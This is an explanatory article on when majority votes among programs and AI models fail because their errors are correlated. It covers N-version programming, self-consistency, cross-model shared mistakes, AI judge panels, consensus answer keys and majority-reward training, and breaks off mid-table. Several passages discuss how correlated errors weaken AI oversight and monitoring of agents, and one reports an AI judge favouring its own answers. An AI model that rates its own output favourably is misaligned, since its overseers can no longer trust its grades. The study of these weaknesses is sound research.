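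Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had apparently never tested independence statistically. A NASA-led group tested it with 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. All of these experiments, including Knight and Leveson's, had the weakness that the programmers were students.

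In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting made the results about 17 times more reliable. Individual programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, while votes among three programs failed on about 40. The measured rates imply that the votes would have failed on only about 1 input per million if the programs had failed independently, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failures by a factor of about 40.

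An error of that size matters most when the required failure rate is tiny. For critical systems in commercial aircraft, the standard is about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at failure rates that low.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

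In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They gave 23 models the original requirements and asked each for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 test cases. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

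If the programs had failed independently, their failures would have coincided on about 115 inputs, but they coincided on 429. Using a different programming language or an agent from a different company often made no difference. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that covers them.

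Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. The drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average is about 173.

About 68% of the groups of three never failed. The rest failed an average of about 416 times, roughly as often as a single program with the geometric mistake, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of its three members share. Voting did remove isolated faults, including those of the very bad program.

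Larger groups would have done better. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a vote among all 48 would have been right on every input. So would a vote among all 27 of the 1986 programs, because no more than eight of them ever failed together. The programs did not fail independently in either experiment, but on every input tested, more were right than wrong. A large vote requires only that most programs be right on each input. Independence determines how quickly a small group can approach that result as it grows, and whether anyone can calculate its reliability from its members' failure rates.

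### Where voting has worked

Competition mathematics suits voting well because wrong answers can spread over many values. In the American AIME contest, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Komiyama and colleagues tested models small enough to run on their own computers on the 2025 contest. A majority vote over very many samples from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was right on 90.0% of the problems, and one over samples from Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was right on 73.0%. A vote that mixed the two models reached 93.3%. That is only one more of the contest's 30 problems than GPT-OSS-20B solved alone, but it shows that a weaker model can help if it makes different mistakes.

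*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success, in an experiment with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves would make about a thousand errors on average over that many moves, and one is enough to spoil the solution.

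Meyerson and colleagues asked the model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next request. For each move, the software kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If the correct answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has all the rest, the chance that the correct one is first to lead by k votes is:

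1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error over the entire puzzle is about 0.1%. If the model were wrong on 10% of the moves, requiring a lead of eight votes would still give about a 98% chance of a perfect solution. If it were wrong on 50% of them, no lead would be large enough to make the vote reliable.

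The system made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues' main condition for this, stated informally, is that the steps are small enough that the model is likely to produce a correct answer and no wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. They could check this condition in advance because the correct move is known for every position. They ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it was never wrong both times on the same step.

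Even so, errors were not fully independent. On a few steps the model was much more likely to be wrong, for no apparent reason, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The error rate also rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten when a response exceeded roughly 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. The software therefore discarded long responses and any in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, because length and format gave some information about reliability that the vote count didn't.

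Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi to study long tasks, though a short conventional program can also solve it. Many real tasks don't divide into a million small steps with one exact answer each. The experiment also tested only whether the model could carry out a plan, because the researchers supplied the same strategy in every request and knew it was correct. If the strategy had been wrong, the samples could have agreed on every move without solving the puzzle.

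## How often do AI models agree on a wrong answer?

A majority vote returns a wrong answer when enough voters make the same mistake. Researchers measure this danger either as the share of wrong answers that agree or as the share of agreed answers that are wrong. The two are easy to confuse. Someone supervising an AI system needs the second, because they can see whether answers agree but not whether they are correct.

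An invented example shows how much the two figures can differ. A model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, several times each. An answer counts as agreed if the model gives it every time.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 500 |
| Right answers with full agreement | 850 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong answers with full agreement | 60 | 300 |
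| **Share of wrong answers that agree** | 60% | 60% |
| **Share of agreed answers that are wrong** | 6.6% | 40% |

Wrong answers match each other equally often in both columns. But the model makes five times as many mistakes on the hard questions, so agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness there.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an extreme case in which all of a model's wrong answers were unanimous. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 77 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. It got two questions wrong, making the same mistake in all five samples. But it gave five identical answers to 75 questions, so only 2.7% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement added no information, because GPT-5's error rate on all 77 questions was nearly the same (2.6%). The unanimous answers were reliable only because GPT-5 was usually right. On a larger set of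 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made none of the correct ones wrong.

### Repeated samples from one model

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They had a model answer each question by always taking the most probable next word. If the answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers with some randomness in the choice of words. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

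They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors for nine models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Asking the same question repeatedly could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes.

These counts don't show whether agreement became more misleading, because they cover only repeated samples of wrong answers. Larger models usually get more questions right, and if they also answer those consistently, the same number of self-consistent errors makes up a smaller share of all agreed answers.

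Tan and colleagues also tested several methods for detecting wrong answers, including one that measures how much the meaning varies from sample to sample. Given one right and one wrong answer, this method rated the wrong one as more suspicious 82% to 92% of the time if the mistake was inconsistent, but only 36% to 54% of the time if it was self-consistent, which is no better than chance. It can do worse than chance because a model's right answers sometimes vary, whereas the self-consistent mistakes never did.

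*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) directly measured how often answers that models agree on are wrong. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course put each of their questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times, collecting 265,000 samples in total. Many of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the table, a run is one student's 50 samples on one question, and agreement is high if at least 40 of the 50 answers match.

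| Model, on GPQA | Runs with high agreement | Share of those runs that were wrong | Share of all runs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% | 48–49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most often, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Since 52% of all its answers were wrong, high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Agreement was more useful for the mini model with step-by-step reasoning, which was wrong on 42% of all answers but 28% of high-agreement ones.

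Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every test, but only weakly. On GPQA, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38. For each model, it was higher on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, at 0.31 to 0.59, as one would expect when wrong answers can vary widely.

GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, so Ding also tested three newer Claude models, taking ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least eight samples agreed, the answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Again, the largest model's samples agreed most often, but it was not the most accurate model. These percentages are based on few questions; the 36% for Opus is about 15 questions. Opus's most common answer was also right on only 58% of the questions, much lower than recent models' usual GPQA scores. The prompts, the choice of questions or something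 else in the set-up may have raised the error rates.

### Why the samples agree

When 40 or more samples give the same wrong answer, the simplest explanation is that the question has a tempting wrong option and each sample arrives at it separately. Something else may also link the samples' answers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to find out how much of the agreement the simple explanation accounts for.

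For each question, they set one run aside and used the others to estimate how often the model chose each option. They then simulated samples by drawing answers independently with those probabilities, and kept the simulated runs in which a wrong answer won. If those runs showed as much agreement as the real ones, a tempting wrong option would be enough to explain the agreement.

When the winning answer in a GPT-4.1 run on GPQA was wrong, it got about 87% of the samples on average, calculated from the published figures. In the simulation, it got about 79%. Across the GPT-4.1 models, simulating tempting options reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

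The students' prompts may account for the rest, since each student wrote their own and a different wording can make a different wrong answer tempting. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferred answers vary from run to run, the simulation more than made up the difference on AIME. They also tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with a single fixed procedure. In those tests, tempting options reproduced essentially all of the agreement, as expected if repeated samples are independent draws once the question and its wording are fixed. But the two groups of tests differed in both models and procedures, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

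Trying a new prompt can reveal more than drawing extra samples with the old one. For GPT-4.1 mini, the winning answer differed between runs by different students on 40% of the GPQA questions. Even when at least 98% of the samples in a run agreed, another student's run produced a different winning answer 17% of the time.

### Long documents

When a model works from a long text, its samples can all be wrong because they neglect the same pages. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi (2026) gave eight models seven tasks, such as summarizing a government report, on texts that averaged between about 3,600 and 18,400 words. They compared a single answer, made by always taking the most probable word, with an answer selected from eight random samples. The selected answer was significantly better in only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

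Only one of the seven tasks, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, used a plain majority vote. No model did significantly better with the vote than with a single answer, and at least three did significantly worse. Some of that loss may come from random sampling, which the single answers didn't use. On the other six tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the best of the eight samples, so a poor choice by GPT-4o could also explain a bad result.

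In a separate experiment, Byerly and Khashabi gave the models 30 documents and asked which one contained the answer to a question. When the right document came last, in nearly 60% of cases none of the eight samples picked it. The models relied too heavily on the early documents, and in one example seven of the eight samples took their answer from the first document. Because the samples shared this bias, comparing them couldn't reliably expose the error. The exact figures are probably out of date, since the models date from 2024 and newer ones may read long texts more evenly.

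### Different models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking models from several companies is safer, given that each company trains its own. They used data from two leaderboards, which publish models' results on standard multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

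| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The rate expected by chance is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four.

Kim and colleagues looked for characteristics that predict this agreement. On HuggingFace, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same basic design. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Their equation predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, but about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

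Models from different companies also aren't always independent of each other. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

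CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the average chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what that chance would be for two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones and with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.74, CAPA is (0.74 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

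Two models can have a positive score without sharing a particular misconception. The comparison assumes that an independent model is equally likely to be right on every question. If the same questions are hard for both models, they will be right together and wrong together more often than they would under that assumption, which raises their score.

Both findings about capable models concern how often models choose the same answer when they are wrong. The share of agreed answers that are wrong can fall even as that rate rises. Suppose two weak models are both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 20%, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. They then agree on a wrong answer for 12% of all questions, so 17% of their agreed answers (12 out of 72) are wrong. Suppose two stronger models are both right on 92% and both wrong on 4%, and choose the same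 wrong option on 75% of the questions they both get wrong. Only about 3% of their agreed answers are wrong, although their mistakes are more alike. However, comparing the stronger models' answers exposes only 25% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 40% for the weak models.

Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure than the 60% on Helm. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, a larger model, Llama 3.1-70B, consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The two results are compatible, because the 9.6% is a share of all those questions, including the ones Llama got right, and counts only errors that Llama repeated in every sample. A different model often exposes a mistake by getting the question right, but if it is wrong too, it tends to choose the same wrong answer.

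Ding's small comparison of models from different companies had a similar result. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would have produced about 5 matches, given how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong. With Opus 4.7 there were 6 matches on 12 questions, which could be chance.

Models can also agree because they all lean in the same direction. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls on 24 large stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time. The majority's call was right 59.9% of the time, judged by the price about a month later, so about four in ten were wrong. Together, the three models provided about as much information as 1.03 independent voters. The calls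 came from one period of 2026 and were mostly on technology stocks, which tend to rise and fall together, so they amount to far fewer separate tests than the number of calls.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models, without internet access, on legal questions that experts had reviewed. On the 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, a vote among all 15 models was less accurate than the best model.

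| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Command R, the weakest model | 57.7% |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, it is too high, because a single model always agrees with itself. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, since the models fail together.

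The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average. Gemini alone did better than the vote, but the researchers needed an answer key to know it was the best model. A user without answers to any of the questions who picked one of the 15 models at random would usually have done worse than the vote.

They also counted 95 questions that all 15 models got right and 5 that all 15 got wrong. Even if the models chose the same wrong option on each of those 5, only 5 of 100 unanimous answers were wrong. The models split on the other 205 questions, and the vote's overall accuracy implies that it was wrong on about 43 of these, or 21%. So the vote was at least four times as likely to be wrong when the models disagreed.

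Some of the five unanimous failures may not be mistakes by the models. One question depended on a document the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point legal scholars disagree on. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tend to choose a specific answer over options like these.

When models were wrong in this test, they very often gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous answers were rarely wrong, but the models were unanimous on only about a third of the questions.

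### Is agreement worthless without a verifier?

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on agreement. They say that extra samples help when a verifier can pick out the correct ones, but mostly repeat the models' shared misconceptions when there is no verifier.

The study tested five open-weight models on yes-or-no questions from four sources: 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions; 100 from BoolQ, which tests factual knowledge; 100 from Com2Sense, which tests common sense; and 100 about events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings, so a vote among all five models at one setting counted 125 answers per question.

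The table compares the average accuracy of single answers with a vote among the same model's samples.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, single | Vote | BoolQ, single | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% | 28.7% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1% | 11.7% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 25.1% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 20.2% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

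Most of the differences are tiny, and with so few questions even the six-point gain for GPT-OSS-20B could be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried four other ways of combining the answers, two of which used the models' stated confidence, but none was consistently better than a single answer. Raising the randomness setting changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

However, the choice of yes-or-no questions weakens their general claim. They describe such questions as the most favorable case for methods of this kind, but for a majority vote these questions are closer to the least favorable, because each has only one wrong answer and so all mistakes on it agree.

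The very low scores on Humanity's Last Exam have another cause. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report testing each proposed question on leading models and rejecting it if the models answered correctly. A yes-or-no question could therefore get in only if those models answered it wrong. Because of this filter, a vote among them would have scored close to zero.

The five models in the later study were not the ones used to choose the questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.7%, or 2 of the 35 questions, when guessing would have been right about half the time. Questions that fool one group of models evidently tend to fool others. But because these questions were chosen for having fooled models, the result can't show how often models agree on a wrong answer in ordinary use.

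Their own mathematics results also count against the claim that voting needs a verifier. They drew 200 samples on each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition-style problems. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on between 3.9% and 25.8% of the problems. Voting without a verifier was therefore right on at least 74% of them, and on 96% for the best model. The researchers used an answer key only to score the results. On AIME problems the range was much wider, from 3.9% wrong to 75.8%.

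The most common answer on MATH was usually right, but when it was wrong, it accounted for 65% to 87% of all the wrong samples. On AIME the share was only 20% to 63%, but for some models the most common answer was still wrong on most problems, because those models rarely found the right answer.

The forecasting questions are a fairer test, since nobody had selected them for being difficult for AI. All the methods did about as well as guessing. But the models saw only the question and had to answer yes or no, and they were fairly small or no longer among the best. So the result doesn't show how well a vote would do among stronger models that could look up recent news.

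Even if these objections are right, when a model's answers all agree, no rule that uses only the votes can tell whether the shared answer is correct, because the votes look the same either way. The votes can still be useful if unanimous mistakes are rare, but establishing that they are rare takes outside evidence.

### Agreement about nothing

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also ran an experiment with no right answers. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to several models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings were meaningless, so any agreement between the models could not have come from knowledge.

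Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would explain, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. This measure corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so two models don't score high just because both often pick "B". If two models used all four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they agreed on about 51% of the strings, instead of the 25% expected by chance.

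Denisov-Blanch and colleagues infer that the models share tendencies that have nothing to do with facts. The result shows that models can agree without any information about the right answer. The reason may be as simple as two models both tending to choose a letter that occurs in the string. Real questions usually contain much more information that a model can use, so we can't tell from this experiment how many shared errors come from such tendencies.

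### What causes shared errors

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since several models may have learned the same misconception from the same public text. The higher agreement between models with the same design or from the same company fits this explanation, but such models share more than their data. On Colombian law, models of similar ability resembled each other more than models from the same company did. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 gave answers closer to Gemini's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much better test would be to train models on different data and compare their mistakes, but none of these studies did that. Tan and colleagues name misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause and leave the question open.

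Later training may explain why a single model repeats the same answer. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to give the kinds of answers that people prefer. Ding suggests that this can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Suppose a model would otherwise give the same wrong answer in 60% of its samples, and the extra training raises this to 95%. The vote still returns that wrong answer, but the larger majority makes it look more reliable. This could explain why GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did without being more accurate, though Ding didn't test this explanation. The extra training would not make models from different companies choose the same wrong answer unless it influenced them in similar ways.

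The order of a question's options can affect which one a model chooses, regardless of their content. Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. Its most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. So 50 samples may match partly because of an option's position in the list, and shuffling the options is an easy way to check.

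Question difficulty may also explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. As models improve, they stop making mistakes on easy questions, and a larger share of the questions they still get wrong will have a tempting wrong option. When two models are both wrong, they could therefore choose the same answer more often even if the models had not become more alike.

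Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. When a key is wrong, two good models may both give the correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Suppose a test has 20 such questions, and it marks two weak models as both wrong on 300 questions and two strong models as both wrong on 40, including those 20 in each case. If each pair gives the same wrong answer on 40% of the questions that both models really got wrong, counting the 20 faulty questions as agreement raises the rate to 44% for the weak pair and 70% for the strong pair.

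A test that keeps only questions that models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, is especially likely to retain wrong answer keys. If a question's key is wrong and a model answers correctly, the filter counts the answer as a failure and keeps the question. Phan and colleagues had experts review the questions, partly to prevent such errors, and invited the public to report any that remained.

After several rounds of checks, the Colombian test still contained a faulty question. One of its options read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models got the question right. Ding found a GPQA question whose listed answer is B, but all four models, from two companies, answered D. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong, and only someone who works through the question can tell which.

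## What happens when agreement is used to grade, label or train AI?

A wrong majority answer misleads the person who asked the question. Developers also use agreement to score models, write answer keys, decide what a model learns and monitor groups of agents. A shared error can do more damage in these uses because later work builds on the result.

| Use | What people count | What the count decides | Where a shared error goes |
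|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Judges' verdicts on an output | The output's score | Into the model's reported quality |
| Labeling | Models' answers to a question with no key | The entry in the answer key | Into every score based on that key |
| Training | A model's own samples | Which samples earn a reward | Into the model itself |
| Watching agents | Agents that act alike | Which agent gets a closer look | Into the idea of normal behavior |

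### Panels of AI judges

Developers often have a language model grade outputs that a program can't check against an answer key, such as essays or medical advice. This practice is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Because a single model may have its own biases, some developers use a jury of several models and take the majority verdict or the average score.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges. In most of the tests, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided, for example, whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common verdict as correct. In another test, the judges chose the better of two AI answers.

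| Task | Best judge | Panel of nine | Panel, if errors were independent | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better AI answer (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Using different companies' models barely helped, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. On MNLI, asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Gemini's errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, so its vote often reinforced their mistakes.

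The best judge did about as well as the panel or better. But nobody could have identified that judge without an answer key, as was also the case on the Colombian law questions. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the average of its members.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Unanimity was therefore a useful sign of correctness, but far weaker than it would have been with independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

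Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct verdict was itself a majority vote and Kohli took a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most. But the judges' errors were just as closely correlated on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on such a vote.

A jury of language models can also confirm another grader's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model, a cheaper and faster grader, had made with high confidence. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong grade on 73 of them. Other models are probably most likely to share a grader's confident errors, so the rate for less confident errors may be lower.

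### Judges compared with doctors

Several recent studies have compared AI juries with doctors and found very different results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and AI judges ranked the same tools by their answers to doctors' questions. The study compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

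| Judge | Average correlation with the specialists |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 |

The jury did worse than two of the three individual judges. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, which helps explain its negative score. However, the AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, so they would have been more useful for identifying it than for ranking the rest.

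Juries did much better in some other studies. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury matched expert panels' scores more closely than a second group of human experts did, though the second group rescored only 30 cases and the jury comparison covered 300. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites another study in which a three-model jury exceeded the level of agreement between clinicians. By contrast, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and a jury did only slightly better. The paper recommends checking a judge against doctors separately for each criterion.

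*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gives a good reason for that advice. Two doctors and a panel of three models labeled 95 conversations in which simulated emergency patients pressured an AI model. The panel agreed almost perfectly with the doctors on whether the model gave in, with a kappa of 0.957 for one doctor and 0.936 for the other, and the doctors' agreement with each other was also 0.936. But the panel's majority never used the label for conversations in which the model avoided the issue, while one doctor used it about five times and the other about ten. The kappas for giving in do not show this difference.

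Sometimes all the judges err in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four models judge whether an AI answer was suitably uncertain when the question left out important facts. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. When two votes were enough to pass an answer, the panel passed 16 answers that this clinician rejected. Requiring all four votes roughly halved that number and raised kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.30 to 0.56. One of the judges, Grok, reached 0.55 alone.

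These figures are uncertain because the comparison included only 50 answers. Requiring unanimity makes sense when judges are too lenient, but it would have made the results worse if these judges had been too harsh. The researchers needed the clinicians to find out which was the case, because the votes alone don't show it.

Experts also disagree, and averaging the scores of a jury of models can hide this. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three examiners with 26 models on answers from the Thai bar exam. On 12 of the 15 items graded, the average scores of all the examiners and models fell in the same narrow range. On the other three, one examiner gave scores of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. The models didn't split evenly between these two positions. Averaging their scores would give a student a single grade, with no sign that the examiners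 disagreed.

### Consensus as an answer key

An answer key written by experts is expensive, so developers sometimes use models' answers instead. According to Kohli, RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test used above, takes some of its labels for factual accuracy from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. Kohli chose the older version so that judges from those two model families would not be graded partly against answers from related models.

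Kim and colleagues measured the effect of using one model as the key. On the Helm leaderboard, they took the most accurate model from each company and rescored the other models by how often they matched it. The substitute keys overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The difference between a model's score and its true accuracy is:

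Score − accuracy = share where both are wrong in the same way − share where the model is right and the key is wrong

For example, suppose a substitute key is right on 800 of 1,000 questions. Suppose also that when a model and the key are both wrong on a question, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers that match the key | Wrong answers that match the key | Score out of 1,000 |
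|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 600 | 560 | 96 | 656 |
| Strong | 900 | 770 | 42 | 812 |
| Perfect | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The perfect model scores lower than the strong one because the strong model repeats some of the answer key's mistakes and gets credit for them. A developer who used this key to choose between the two would pick the less accurate model. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges tend to favor models whose mistakes resemble their own.

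But agreement among models can also expose mistakes in human-written answer keys. Possible examples include the GPQA question whose listed answer all four models rejected and the faulty question in the Colombian law test. The panel of models in PROBE likewise accepted many bugs missing from the official list.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 30 of them. Several strong models all disagree with the key on 40 questions. The key is wrong on 24 of these, and the models share a mistake on the other 16. A person who reviews those 40 questions will find most of the key's errors. Weaker models might all disagree with the key on 120 questions, with the key wrong on 12 and the models sharing a mistake on 108, so only one review in ten would find an error in the key.

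This works because the models' answer contradicts the key's, so at least one must be wrong if the question has a single answer. Replacing the key's answer automatically is risky. In the example with strong models, it would correct 24 entries but make 16 correct ones wrong, and the test would then mark the models' shared mistakes as right.

Kohli's results illustrate why someone has to check the cases where AI judges agree with each other but not with people. On 51 of the MNLI pairs, all nine judges rejected the human majority's verdict. About half of their verdicts on those pairs were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. Much of this disagreement is more likely due to a tendency among the models to answer "contradiction" than to human mistakes.

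### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward usually comes from a known answer or a test. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues replaced the known answer with a majority vote and called the method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The software samples a batch of the model's answers to a question and takes the most common one as a provisional label. It gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest, updates the model, and repeats the process with new samples.

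Training a small mathematics model on the majority vote among its own answers more than doubled its score on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, without access to the correct answers. This is possible because the majority answer is often more accurate than a single sample, and training teaches the model to give that answer more often.

A simplified example shows how this helps and how it goes wrong. Suppose a model gives one answer in 40% of its samples, another in 35%, and scattered answers in the rest, and that the batches are large enough for the most common answer always to win. Each update multiplies the winning answer's share by 1.5, then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%.

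| Updates | Share of the leading answer | Share of the runner-up | Chance that 16 samples don't include the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 0.4% |
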